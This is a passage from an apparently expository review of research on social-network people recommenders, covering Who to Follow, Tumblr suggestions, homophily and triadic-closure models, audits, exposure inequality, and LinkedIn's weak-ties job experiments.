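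Users may prefer names they recognise, or the suggestions of popular accounts may be better because Twitter knows more about who likes them. Su and colleagues couldn't tell which, and they didn't estimate how much of the 50 percent boost comes from acceptance rates and how much from the slower natural growth of large accounts. If users choose celebrities because they like them, changing the list of candidates will only partly offset popular accounts' advantage.

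### Limits of the before-and-after comparison

Twitter gave Who to Follow to all its users within about a week, so no comparable group went without it. The researchers had to assume that, without the recommender, users would have kept forming new ties at roughly the July rate. The recommender is by far the most likely cause of the overall increase, because the jump was sudden, it remained after they adjusted for user growth and the day of the week, and Twitter released no other major product at the time. The finer comparisons between small and large accounts rest on the same assumption but could more easily be wrong, for instance if users were unusually interested in celebrities for a few weeks.

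A comparison over a few weeks also cannot separate ties that would never otherwise have formed from ties that would have formed later anyway. Some users who followed a singer through a suggestion in August would have found her by Christmas, just as some of Rowling's followers would eventually have found the accounts she retweeted. The long-run increase in ties is therefore probably smaller than 22 percent. But new ties can also lead to further ties for years, and the comparison captures only the first of these.

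The researchers also reconstructed the dates of ties from a snapshot of the network taken in August 2011, so ties that users had made and dropped before then are missing. This helps to exclude follows that people soon regretted, but it also means that the figures do not count every follow users made. The data on suggestions and acceptance come from 2015, five years after the launch, because Twitter no longer had the earlier records.

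Attention can be unevenly spread even in a network without a recommender. Without algorithmic suggestions, Twitter users might have relied on published lists of accounts to follow, which Su and colleagues note could have produced an even stronger cumulative advantage.

### Popular but varied suggestions on Tumblr

Tumblr's records also let researchers compare ties that came from a suggestion with ties that did not. Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, analysed almost seven billion follows among 130 million Tumblr blogs, and a smaller network from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Flickr also suggests contacts, but the researchers had no record of those suggestions, so their findings on recommendation come only from Tumblr. They classed a follow made from January 2015 onwards as recommended if the user had seen the blog among her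 suggestions shortly before.

The typical recommended tie led to a blog with about ten times as many followers as the typical spontaneous tie did. Timing could explain part of this difference, because people tend to follow popular blogs soon after joining and friends of friends later. But recommended blogs were still more popular when the researchers compared users who followed the same number of blogs.

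Recommended ties also stayed closer to the user's existing circle. Aiello and Barbieri examined each user's ego-network, meaning the accounts she follows and the ties among them. Following a recommended account increased the average distance between members of this network by 5 percent less than following one spontaneously. Spontaneous ties were also far more likely to add someone with no connection to anyone the user already followed. However, about 27 percent of recommended ties closed no triangles, because Tumblr had based those suggestions only on the topics a user liked.

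So far this agrees with the results from Twitter. But Aiello and Barbieri also found that suggestions made users' choices more varied. They grouped people who had joined Tumblr within 30 days of each other and whose first few follows were the same blogs in the same order. Within each group, they compared users whose next follow came from a suggestion with users whose next follow was spontaneous. They measured variety by normalised entropy,

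H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) / log₂ N

where N is the number of users and p(x) is the share of them who chose blog x. The measure is 0 if everyone picks the same blog and 1 if everyone picks a different one.

Suppose eight new users all start by following the same film blog. Four ignore Tumblr's suggestions. Three of them then follow the same small fan site and the fourth picks something else, which gives an entropy of 0.41. The other four accept suggestions and choose four different blogs, each with a million followers, for an entropy of 1. The suggestions led these users to more popular blogs but also made their choices less alike. In about 25,000 matched groups of actual users, those who took suggestions consistently showed more variety.

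Su and colleagues asked which accounts gain followers, while Aiello and Barbieri asked whether similar users end up following different accounts. A recommender can concentrate attention on popular accounts while spreading each group of similar users across more of those accounts. On Tumblr, the suggestion box may have contributed to this spread, because it showed four blogs at a time and reshuffled them at random whenever the page reloaded.

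The evidence for variety is weaker than the evidence for popularity. The groups matched on joining date and first follows, but not on interests or activity, and people who accept suggestions may already be more adventurous. The test also covered only users' first few follows, so the result might not hold for somebody who already follows 300 blogs and whose suggestions come mostly from her existing circle.

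Neither study settles what happens on services where people mainly connect with people they know. Aiello and Barbieri caution that their results may not apply to Facebook or LinkedIn, because people on Tumblr and Flickr mainly follow topics. Facebook also seems to largely lack the audience overlap that slowed the growth of Twitter's celebrities. Su and colleagues cite earlier research in which Facebook users' number of friends of friends rose almost in step with their number of friends, perhaps because Facebook friendships are mutual and limited to 5,000 per person. Friend suggestions on Facebook may therefore give popular people a smaller advantage than Who to Follow gave them on Twitter.

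## How suggestions can amplify the preference for similar people

In mathematical models, friend-of-friend suggestions can make a network more segregated, because a user's contacts tend to resemble her, but such suggestions don't always have this effect. The outcome depends on how much people favour similar others when they respond to a suggestion, and on how they would have met without suggestions.

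### How strongly people prefer similar strangers

In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) introduced strangers at random to separate people's preferences from their chances to meet. They created eight bot accounts that looked like ordinary people, half Democrats and half Republicans. They then took Twitter users who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News and randomly chose which bot would follow each user.

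Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back a bot from their own party as one from the other party. The gap was 9.3 percentage points, which implies follow-back rates of about 14 and 5 percent. Democrats and Republicans showed the preference equally, and whether the bot displayed its allegiance strongly or mildly made no significant difference. By comparison, a single mutual contact raised follow-backs by 35 percent in the later experiment on X, which had different subjects.

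Existing friendships or a recommender can't explain this result, because the bots were strangers to everyone they followed. But the result is based on only 842 politically active users. The researchers had planned to follow 6,000 over two weeks, but Twitter blocked the bots after two days. Each bot also retweeted posts from its own side, so some users may have wanted the posts more than the connection.

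*Discrimination in the Formation of Academic Networks* (Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna, 2025) describes a similar experiment among economists on Twitter, in which bots posed as PhD students. Users followed back White students 12 percent more often than Black students, women 25 percent more often than men, and students at top-ranked universities 21 percent more often than those at lower-ranked ones.

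These averages show discrimination, which is not quite the same as homophily. If economists at all universities favour students from famous ones, those students gain followers from every group, and the network does not split. A preference divides a network only when each group favours its own members, as the partisans did.

### A calculation with two groups

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how friend-of-friend introductions can magnify a preference for similar people. It does not estimate the effect on any platform.

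Imagine a service with equal numbers of cyclists and swimmers. Everyone accepts similar people r times as readily as dissimilar people, and drops a random old tie for each new one. If users meet at random, half of the people a cyclist meets are cyclists. The share of her new ties that stay within the group is then

r / (r + 1)

With r = 1.8, this is 1.8/2.8, or 64 percent. The network settles at that level because the people she meets do not depend on her existing ties.

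Now suppose that users meet only through friends. Let s be the share of ties that join people from the same group. A two-step walk from a cyclist ends at another cyclist if both steps stay within a group or if both cross over, so the chance is

q = s² + (1 − s)²

Taking acceptance into account, the share of new ties within the group is

rq / (rq + 1 − q)

In a perfectly mixed network, s and q are both one half, so 64 percent of the first new ties are within the group, as before. But once the whole network has reached 64 percent, 54 percent of the friends of friends that a cyclist meets are cyclists. She still prefers them by the same factor, so 68 percent of the next round of ties are within the group, and 70 percent of the round after that. The process stops when new ties have the same mix as old ones. For r between 1 and 2, that happens at

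s = (r − √(r(2 − r))) / (2(r − 1))

which gives 75 percent when r = 1.8.

| Preference for similar people, r | Within-group ties, random introductions | Within-group ties, friend-of-friend introductions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 63% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 75% |
| 1.95 | 66% | 86% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% |

Friend-of-friend introductions strengthen a mild preference for similar people only slightly, but they strengthen it a great deal as it approaches 2. From 2 upward, the two groups separate completely. With no preference, even a segregated network becomes mixed. If 75 percent of a cyclist's friends are cyclists, only 62.5 percent of her friends' friends are, so friend-of-friend introductions are more mixed than her current friends.

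The partisan preference on Twitter was nearly 3, well above the threshold, yet Twitter has not split into two unconnected networks. One reason is that people don't meet only through friends. If half of all introductions are random and half come through friends, a preference of 3 leads to 82 percent of ties being within groups, compared with 75 percent when all introductions are random.

### Estimates from real networks

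This calculation is a special case of the model by Asikainen and colleagues. In their version, a person meets a friend of a friend with probability c and a random member of the network otherwise. The groups can differ in size and in how strongly they prefer their own members.

The researchers used the model to estimate how much of the homophily in real networks comes from people's preferences. One network consisted of links between 1,224 American political blogs in 2005. If the bloggers had met only at random, they would have needed to favour their own side by a factor of nine or ten to produce the observed links. If they had met only through existing links, a factor of about two would have been enough. The true factor is presumably between these two estimates, but the researchers could not observe how the bloggers found one another.

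The range of estimates is narrower where preferences are weaker. In a network of 2.2 million mobile phone users, women's estimated preference for calling other women was a factor of 1.25 assuming they met only at random, and 1.17 assuming they met only through contacts. For men on the music site Last.fm, the estimate rose slightly when the researchers allowed for friend-of-friend ties. Triadic closure can therefore make a group's preference look weaker than it is, as well as stronger.

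The estimates assume that the network has settled and that nothing else affects who meets whom. The second assumption is a strong one for some of the data. On Facebook, students at the University of Pennsylvania were more likely to befriend others in their own year, but they also attended the same lectures. The model doesn't account for shared lectures separately, so it may attribute some of their effect to preference.

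The calculation above assumes that the two groups are symmetric, which rules out an outcome the full model can produce. When most introductions come through friends, a small imbalance can grow until one group forms a core. Members of the core connect mostly with one another, and members of the other group also connect mostly with the core, even though they prefer people from their own group. If the groups start out equal, which one becomes the core can depend on chance.

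Amplification needs only a few replacements per tie, while a core may take hundreds to form. A network's final state also depends partly on where it started. If the cyclists became less choosy after years of separation, the separation might persist, because few swimmers would be left among their friends' friends. Asikainen and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to reduce segregation should act early.

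### When closing triangles brings groups together

Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that triadic closure can work against homophily. If people usually connect with similar others, then two people who share a friend but aren't connected may well be unconnected because they differ, and triadic closure connects them.

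The researchers' first model is a network in which two people from the same group have a tie with probability p, and two people from different groups have one with probability q. When p is greater than q, the network is homophilous. The researchers then connect a random pair who share a contact but have no tie to each other. They prove that, in a large network, this raises the expected share of ties between groups if and only if p is greater than q. The result holds for any number of groups, even if the groups differ in size.

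In a network where 25 percent of ties cross between groups, about 37.5 percent of unconnected friends of friends belong to different groups. Connecting a random pair of them therefore makes the network slightly more mixed, on average.

Abebe and colleagues also prove that, for groups of equal size in a homophilous network, closing a random triangle increases mixing less than adding a random tie, which would cross between groups half the time. They call the comparison with the earlier network the absolute effect, and the comparison with some other new tie the relative effect.

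But few people make friends at random. If people instead pick strangers with a preference of 1.8 for their own group, about 36 percent of those ties cross between groups, slightly less than the 37.5 percent for friend-of-friend ties. Friend-of-friend ties can therefore make a network more mixed than it was, but less mixed than random meetings would have made it and a little more mixed than meetings shaped by this preference would have.

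They find a stronger effect in a second model, in which the network grows. Each newcomer chooses some similar and some dissimilar people, then connects to some of their contacts. If every newcomer makes 12 ties and chooses them all directly, nine to similar people and three to dissimilar ones, 25 percent of the network's ties will cross between groups. If she instead chooses six similar people and two dissimilar ones, and finds the other four through these friends, three of them through similar friends, the paper's formula gives a long-run share of 30 percent. The number of ties and the newcomer's initial preference are the same in both cases, so the increase comes from triadic closure.

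Abebe and colleagues tested this second model on more than 1.5 million computer science papers, treating citations as ties and research fields as groups. The estimated effects of triadic closure closely matched the theory. Citations are a sensible test case because researchers do find papers through the reference lists of other papers. However, the match is weak evidence about friendships, because authors cannot decline a citation and may not feel the loyalty to a field that voters feel to a party.

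### The assumption about acceptance

The two groups of researchers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people treat friends of friends. Asikainen and colleagues assume that people are as choosy about friends of friends as about strangers. Abebe and colleagues object that this builds homophily into triadic closure. They rerun a version of the model in which people favour their own group among strangers but accept friends of friends from either group equally. In that version, more triadic closure makes the network less segregated.

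The example of the cyclists and swimmers shows how much this choice affects the result. In the third row of the table below, the rate at which people accept friends of friends is the average of their rates for similar and dissimilar strangers.

| How people meet | Preference for similar people | Within-group ties |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 1.8 | 64% |
| Half at random, half through friends | 1.8 in both cases | 67% |
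| Half at random, half through friends | 1.8 for strangers, none for friends of friends | 58% |
| All through friends | 1.8 | 75% |
| All through friends | None | 50% |

Introductions through friends increase segregation from 64 to 67 percent in one case and reduce it to 58 percent in the other. Both results follow from their assumptions, so choosing between them requires evidence about how people behave.

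The bots in the partisan experiment had no mutual contacts with the users, so the experiment does not show how a mutual friend affects the preference for similar people. Seeing Ben's name beside Chloe's might lead Ana to overlook a political difference that would have put her off in a stranger. But a friend suggestion usually comes with a photograph and a profile, so Ana can still be choosy. A mutual friend probably weakens the preference without eliminating it. An experiment that varied both the bot's party and whether it shared a contact with the user could measure this directly.

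### Ranked lists are not random triangles

Abebe and colleagues model triangles as closing at random, but a recommender puts the best-scoring candidates at the top of a list. For example, suppose a network has two groups of 500 people, and everyone has about 67 contacts in their own group and 22 in the other. Two unconnected people share ten contacts on average if they are in the same group and six if they are not. A random walk through friends would reach the other group 37.5 percent of the time. But if a recommender suggests the ten people with the most shared contacts, nearly all of them will come from the user's own group. Users who accept these suggestions will make the network more segregated, even if they have no preference for their own group.

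A recommender that learns from which suggestions users accept can have a similar effect, even without shared contacts. Suppose that people meet only through a recommender, which learns that users accept similar people 1.8 times as readily and therefore shows them 1.8 times as often. The preference then applies twice, once in the ranking and once in the user's decision, for a combined factor of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. As a result, 76 percent of new ties are within the group, compared with 64 percent for random introductions.

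In practice, recommenders combine shared contacts with signs of similarity. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026) describes the joint effects of homophily and triadic closure as still poorly understood. The models show which effects are possible, but the design of a particular recommender could determine whether it strengthens or weakens the preference for similar people.

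### An audit of Who to Follow

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested Twitter's live recommender without access to its internals. In September 2022, shortly before the American midterm elections, they created 20 Twitter accounts with blank profiles. Each account first followed one Democratic or Republican Senate candidate in one of five close races.

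Half of the accounts then followed everyone Who to Follow suggested, typically four to six people twice a day. The other half instead followed accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted. After three to eight weeks, the researchers compared the resulting networks with those of 928 real users who followed the same candidates. They classified an account as left- or right-leaning if at least 80 percent of its election-related retweets came from one side.

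| | Grown through Who to Follow | Grown through retweets | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning accounts followed, after starting with a Democrat | 41% | 51% | 47% |
| Right-leaning accounts followed, after starting with a Republican | 20% | 79% | 43% |
| Share of possible ties among followed accounts that existed, Democratic start | 18% | 7% | not measured |
| The same, Republican start | 19% | 13% | not measured |

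The recommender led the test accounts into tightly connected groups, as one would expect from friend-of-friend suggestions. Ties within these groups were also more often mutual. Yet the groups were more politically varied than both the groups built from retweets and the networks of real followers. Two of the accounts that started with a Republican ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts. A dense network, which researchers often take as a sign of an echo chamber, can evidently contain people with different political views.

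The test accounts accepted everyone they were shown, which corresponds to r = 1 in the calculation above. The audit therefore measured Twitter's suggestions, but not what happens when partisans choose among them. Real followers had more one-sided networks than the test accounts. This is consistent with users' choices adding homophily but does not prove it, because real users also find accounts in many other ways and have often been on the platform for years.

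Building a network by following retweets is an especially partisan baseline for comparison, because politicians and their supporters tend to retweet their own side. Many of the followed accounts were neutral, so a smaller share of right-leaning accounts does not mean an equally large gain for the left. The test accounts never liked or posted anything, so Twitter had little information about their supposed politics. A recommender that knew more about its users might have suggested more people like them.

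Most groups had only five accounts, so a few early follows could also have shaped the results. But the difference among Republicans is large. All five accounts that grew through retweets ended up with a strong majority of right-leaning contacts, while those that relied on Who to Follow averaged 20 percent right-leaning contacts. The audit is good evidence that Twitter's recommender did not, by itself, draw new users into one-party networks in late 2022, but it is much weaker evidence about X today.

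Who a user follows also affects what she reads. A follow-up with 18 of the same accounts, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025), compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The politics of the followed accounts predicted the slant of the posts better than the type of feed did. The algorithmic feed shifted posts slightly to the right for all groups. These results don't show whether the posts changed anyone's opinions.

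### Which group becomes more visible

Homophily also affects who gets suggested. If members of one group follow each other more than members of another do, their friends' friends will include more of their own group, and the recommender may suggest that group's members more often than its size would warrant.

Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau studied this on Instagram in *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018). Their data covered about 550,000 users, 54 percent of them women, according to the Columbia News article *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*. Yet men held most of the accounts with the most connections. The researchers attribute this to a difference in homophily, as men favoured men more strongly than women favoured women. The difference remained after they accounted for how much people posted.

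The data came from before Instagram introduced friend-of-friend prompts, so the researchers calculated whom two simple methods, the Adamic–Adar score and the two-step random walk, would have suggested. The gap between men and women at the top was wider in these suggestions than in the existing connections, as Stoica (2020) explained in a later presentation. The results show that two common methods would have favoured men in that network, but not that Instagram's own recommender did.

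A single round of suggestions cannot show whether such a gap keeps growing. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) simulated 20 rounds on a network of 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network. In each round, a fifth of the users received three suggestions, and partly random rules determined which ones they accepted. The researchers also created versions of the real network with different levels of homophily and minority sizes.

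In one version, the minority made up 10 percent of users but sent half of its ties to its own members, while the majority had no preference. In another, the minority made up 30 percent and sent 5 percent of its ties to its own members. Across the experiments, a sufficiently homophilous minority got more than its share of exposure from every recommender tested, while a minority that mostly followed the majority got less than its share. Homophily affected how fast the gap grew, and the minority's size affected how large it got. The acceptance rule mattered less than the starting network and the algorithm.

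Members of a group did not share equally in its gain. After a few rounds, some of the recommenders directed most new ties to a few very popular people, in both the minority and the majority. Someone with few followers could therefore remain almost invisible even in a favoured group.

*Stronger together?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that sticking together generally helps minorities. In its model networks, more ties within a minority reduced the group's structural visibility when it made up less than 25 percent of the population. Each tie to a fellow member replaced one to the larger group, where most of the opportunities were. This seems to contradict the gains of the 10 percent minority on Tuenti, but the two studies used different networks and measures of advantage, and the majority in that version of Tuenti was unusually open to the minority.

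*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) compared five algorithms and also found that the majority's behaviour was important. The paper was reprinted in Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). This comparison too was a simulation, on artificial networks of 1,000 accounts. In each of 30 rounds, every account followed its top suggestion and dropped one existing follow at random. The researchers defined a minority's visibility as its share of the top tenth of accounts by PageRank, a score that is high for accounts with many well-connected followers.

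Three of the algorithms gave similar results: personalised PageRank, a simplified version of Who to Follow, and a count of two-step paths. With a 30 percent minority, they produced the following changes.

| Starting network | Effect of the three algorithms on the minority |
|---|---|
| Both groups prefer the other group | Less visible |
| Both groups prefer their own members equally strongly | Less visible |
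| Both groups prefer their own members, the minority more strongly | Can become more visible |
| One group prefers its own members, the other prefers that group too | Little change |

The second and third rows help reconcile these results with the Instagram study. A minority gains from homophily only if it is more homophilous than the majority, as the men on Instagram were. If the two groups are equally homophilous, the larger group has the advantage, and suggestions reinforce that advantage.

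The second row also shows that suggestions can increase segregation even when users have no preferences. Every account accepted its top suggestion, and the three algorithms still raised the share of the majority's ties that stayed within the majority. Abebe and colleagues had proved that closing random triangles reduces segregation in their homophilous networks and raises a minority's average centrality relative to the majority's. Two likely reasons for the difference are that the simulation always chose the top candidate and that its networks contained very popular accounts.

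The fifth algorithm, Node2Vec, suggests accounts with similar embeddings. It was the only one that made follower counts more equal, and it changed the minority's visibility less than the others. Ferrara and colleagues consider it a promising alternative, but they did not test whether real users would like its suggestions. A company that ranks suggested accounts by how likely users are to accept them would need to know this before adopting Node2Vec.

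## Randomised experiments on whom people are shown

Simulations can't show how real users would respond to Node2Vec or any other recommender. To find out, a company can randomly assign users to groups, show each group different suggestions and compare what happens. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in age, sociability and everything else, so a clear difference that appears later probably comes from the suggestions.

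A company can directly observe whether the groups form different ties. Changes in the users themselves are harder to detect, and researchers have mostly relied on data the company already records, such as visits, likes and job applications.

### Four algorithms at IBM

IBM ran an early comparison of four recommendation algorithms on SocialBlue, a social network for its employees. Daly and colleagues (2010) divided users into groups of about 600 and showed each group suggestions from only one algorithm, according to Su and colleagues' study of Who to Follow. One algorithm suggested friends of friends, while others looked for people with similar content. The researchers then examined how many ties people had, how often their contacts were connected to each other, and how active they were.

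The algorithms produced different networks. Abdollahpouri and colleagues give the example of betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. If Ben is the only link between his office and his climbing club, every path between the two groups runs through him, and his betweenness is high. A friend-of-friend recommender that introduces someone at the office to someone at the club creates a path that doesn't go through him.

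As on Twitter, friend-of-friend suggestions favoured people who were already popular. But the groups were small for a study of network structure. People in one group belong to the same network, so 600 users do not provide 600 independent measurements of its shape.

### Friend suggestions on Kwai

*People You May Know* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a large randomised experiment with friend suggestions on Kwai, a short-video app. The suggestions gave users larger, denser networks with more varied contacts, and the effects grew over time.

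A network can become denser and more varied at once. Suppose a new user follows only a few unconnected comedians, then follows six old classmates and six colleagues the app suggests. Her network becomes denser because most of the classmates know each other, as do most of the colleagues. It also becomes more varied because it now includes two more social circles.

Kwai users' networks also became more reciprocal, whereas on Twitter the share of reciprocated ties fell after the launch of Who to Follow. This difference may have arisen because Kwai suggested fewer celebrities and more people whom users knew.

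People who received suggestions posted, watched and interacted with others more. Wang and colleagues then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for groups in which a treatment has an unusually large or small effect. Younger people, men, city dwellers and users who had only begun to build their networks responded most.

In a study of a workplace social network, Abdollahpouri and colleagues report that new users who received suggestions of people were more engaged and more likely to keep using the site, and that suggesting active people had a particular impact.

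### Contacts from different circles on Twitter

A platform can suggest people from one social circle or from several. The theory of structural diversity predicts that this choice affects users' behaviour. For example, someone should be more likely to take up exercise if two college friends and two colleagues exercise than if four college friends do. Earlier studies had found that people with contacts from separate circles were more likely to join and use social networks, but none had randomly varied which circles the contacts came from.

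*An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on a random sample of 4.2 million people who joined Twitter in 2016. New users first saw accounts related to topics they had chosen, then a page of suggestions based largely on their phone and email contacts. The researchers changed only the second page.

They treated two accounts as similar if the same people followed both:

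similarity = shared followers / √(followers of the first account × followers of the second)

For example, if one account has 400 followers, another has 100 and they share ten, their similarity is 10/√(400 × 100), or 0.05. Twitter's system could supply scores only for each account's 40 most similar accounts, so the researchers set all other scores to zero.

The software sorted candidates into separate clusters by linking similar ones to each other. A new user's three largest clusters might be colleagues, former classmates and fellow climbers. Her experimental group determined which 20 suggestions she saw first.

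| Group | First 20 suggestions |
|---|---|
| Low diversity | 20 colleagues |
| Medium diversity | 10 colleagues and 10 classmates |
| High diversity | 7 colleagues, 7 classmates and 6 climbers |
| Control | Twitter's usual suggestions |

Only about 500,000 people, or 12 percent of the sample, had clusters large enough to produce all three lists. The researchers randomly assigned these people to the four groups.

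The lists had little lasting effect on users who chose freely. Among people who ended up following 30 accounts, for example, the three treatment groups had similarly diverse networks, because users mixed the promoted suggestions with other accounts. Su and colleagues therefore focused on the roughly 2 percent who followed exactly the 20 promoted accounts, often by pressing a "follow all" button. The experiment had 500,000 people in four groups, so this left about 2,500 in each.

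In this subgroup, the suggestions did change the networks. Average similarity was 0.084 in the low-diversity group and 0.051 in the high-diversity group. For the two accounts in the example above, that would be like sharing 17 followers rather than 10. The gap persisted as people's networks developed.

Yet the researchers detected no difference in the groups' behaviour. They counted a user as retained if she visited Twitter at least once between 90 and 120 days after joining. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the high- and low-diversity groups ran from −4 to 7 percent of the average retention rate. This rules out a large effect, but not one of a few percent. The groups also posted and liked similar numbers of tweets in their first 30 days.

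In Twitter's ordinary records, by contrast, new users with more diverse networks were more likely to stay. This pattern was much weaker among people who qualified for the experiment and saw the usual suggestions. Su and colleagues conclude that people who form diverse networks on their own differ from others in ways that affect whether they stay. For instance, if young people had more varied contacts and also liked Twitter more, diversity and retention would be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

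The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers studied only people who accepted every suggestion. Random assignment made the original groups comparable, but people who would follow 20 colleagues might differ from people who would follow users from three circles. However, a similar share of each group accepted every suggestion, between 1.8 and 2.1 percent, and these people had similar devices, countries, languages and email providers across the groups. Selection could have hidden a large effect only by cancelling it almost exactly. The result may still not apply to the 98 percent of users who were choosier.

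### Weak ties and new jobs on LinkedIn

LinkedIn's experiments concerned a more consequential outcome, finding a job. MIT News' *The power of weak ties in gaining new employment* explains that researchers from LinkedIn and several universities used them to test Granovetter's theory of weak ties. The theory had been hard to test because people who are good at networking may have more weak ties and also be better at finding jobs. LinkedIn could give comparable people different ties by changing People You May Know at random.

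The first wave, in 2015, included more than four million people, who formed over 19 million new ties. The second, in 2019, included more than 16 million people, who formed about two billion ties, submitted over 70 million job applications and started 600,000 new jobs. UPI reported that the experiments had "generated" the ties and jobs, but the totals include every tie formed and job started while the experiments ran, and many of these people would have found jobs anyway.

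The researchers measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was the number of messages that two people exchanged after connecting. The other was the overlap between their contacts before they connected:

tie strength = M / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ − M − 2)

Here M is the number of contacts that people i and j share, and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are their total numbers of contacts. If two people have 100 and 150 contacts and share 10, their tie strength is 10/238, or about 0.04. If they share 50, it is 50/198, or about 0.25.

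To link jobs to ties, the researchers counted a "job transmission" when a user joined a company where a contact had worked for at least a year, and the two had connected at least a year before the move. Suppose Ben joins an engineering firm in 2015, Ana connects with him in 2016, and she joins the firm in 2018. Ana's move counts even if Ben never mentioned the vacancy. A single case is therefore weak evidence that a tie led to a job, but if a version of the algorithm that creates more weak ties also leads to more such moves, the ties probably contributed.

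### How the researchers isolated the effect of a tie

LinkedIn could choose whom to suggest but couldn't make users accept. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on the differences in ties that the random assignment produced.

Suppose one version of People You May Know leads 100,000 users to form 10,000 more weak ties than a group of the same size that sees another version. Later, 20 more people in the first group than in the second move to a contact's company. If the version affected jobs only through these ties, it produced an average of one extra move for every 500 extra weak ties. In practice, a version could change the numbers of both weak and strong ties, so the researchers compared several versions to separate the two effects.

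The method fails if the versions affected jobs other than through new connections. The researchers found no sign that the versions changed how much people posted or messaged, apart from the effects of the new connections, and LinkedIn had not changed its job recommendations as part of the tests. The estimates also assume little interference, meaning that one user's treatment had little effect on another user's outcome.

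### An inverted U

| Measure of tie strength | Pattern in ordinary data | Estimate from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared contacts | Job moves are more common through stronger ties | Job moves increase up to about ten shared contacts, then decrease |
| Messages exchanged | Job moves are more common through stronger ties | The weakest ties lead to the most job moves and the strongest to the fewest |

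Ordinary data may exaggerate the value of strong ties because close colleagues often have the same skills. Two nurses who trained together may end up at the same hospital without either helping the other get the job. The experiment avoids this problem by comparing people whose ties differ because of random assignment.

The inverted U for shared contacts modifies Granovetter's theory. A person who shares no contacts with Ana may work in a field where she couldn't get a job, or may hardly know what she does. A person who shares 50 contacts with her probably hears about the same vacancies as she does. Someone in between may know of suitable jobs that Ana has missed. This explanation fits the curve, but the experiment did not record which vacancies people heard about or from whom.

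According to a New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald, moderately weak contacts were about twice as effective for finding jobs as strong ones. But the estimated chance that any one new tie would lead to a job move was well below 1 percent, so a user would need to form hundreds of such ties to expect one job.

The estimates for the inverted U come from the 2015 wave, in which nearly 99 percent of the data were from the United States. The 2019 wave was too recent for the researchers to count job moves that took a year or more, so they counted job applications in the following three months. Weak ties led to more applications overall, especially in industries that use a lot of software or allow remote work, but strong ties led to more in less digital industries. Sinan Aral, an MIT professor and co-author, suggested that a wide range of contacts is more useful in digital industries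 because they change quickly, but he called for more research into the reasons.

The people who saw the suggestions were slightly younger and more active in looking for work than other LinkedIn members, so the results may not apply to people who rarely visit the site. Even so, this is strong evidence that changing a people recommender can affect users' working lives. As of 2022, LinkedIn had not changed People You May Know in response, but it had used the findings in other features, including one that notifies members when a contact, or a contact's contact, is hiring.

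LinkedIn did not notify the people in these experiments, and critics objected. Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, told The New York Times that some users seemed to have had better access to jobs, and that researchers need to consider such long-term consequences. LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy, which allows research with members' data, and had worked "without any experimentation on members". That claim is hard to reconcile with randomly assigning 20 million members to different algorithms. The New York Times also noted that the privacy policy does not explicitly tell members that LinkedIn may run tests on them. Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn researcher and co-author, said in a statement quoted by UPI that everyone was better off and "no one worse off", but the study doesn't establish this. If moderately weak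 ties lead to more jobs than strong ones, people whom LinkedIn steered towards strong ties probably had slightly worse prospects than other groups, though perhaps no worse than without the experiment. However, the researchers did not know in advance which version would help most, and MIT's ethics board approved the study.

### Showing what two people have in common

A platform can also influence whom people befriend without changing whom it suggests. Sun and Taylor (2019), in *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation*, tested this on a large social network where users could swipe through the profiles of people they might want to add. When a user had a hometown, current city, employer, school or interest in common with the person in a profile, the software randomly showed or hid each shared trait.

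The experiment included more than 50 million pairs of viewers and profiles. Because the researchers randomised pairs instead of users, the same viewer might see a shared hometown highlighted on one profile and not on the next. The order of the profiles did not depend on the treatment. Recipients of a request saw the same notification in every case, so any effect came from the viewer's decision.

Showing shared traits raised friend requests by 2.1 percent for pairs with one trait in common and by 8.9 percent for pairs with three, although few pairs had three. Completed friendships rose by 1.3 percent for pairs with one shared trait and by 3.5 percent for pairs with two.

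The effect was much larger for people without a mutual friend. Friendships between them rose by 7.3 percent if they had one trait in common and 10.3 percent if they had two. Pairs with a mutual friend showed no significant increase. Sun and Taylor explain this by how much the viewer learns. If a viewer already thinks there is a probability p that she shares a trait with someone, then displaying it increases her interest by

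β × (1 − p)

where β is how much she cares about the trait. Suppose Ana sees a stranger's profile and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they grew up in the same town. If the app confirms it, her interest rises by 0.9β. If they have a mutual friend, she might already think the chance is 50 percent, and her interest rises by only 0.5β.

The researchers found further support for this idea when they compared rare and common hometowns. They measured surprise in bits, as −log₂ p, so a hometown that a viewer shares with half of all profiles counts as one bit, and one she shares with one profile in 1,024 counts as ten. For pairs with no mutual friend, displaying a rarer hometown generally had a larger effect. The effect on friendships seemed to vanish when there was a mutual friend. The formula alone explains this only if those viewers were already almost certain that they had a trait in common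 with the other person. A mutual friend may also matter more to people than a shared hometown.

The new friendships were as active as others, judging by likes and comments, and the site adopted the display for all users. But fewer than one in a thousand profile views led to a friendship, so a 10 percent increase would add at most about 100 friendships per million views.

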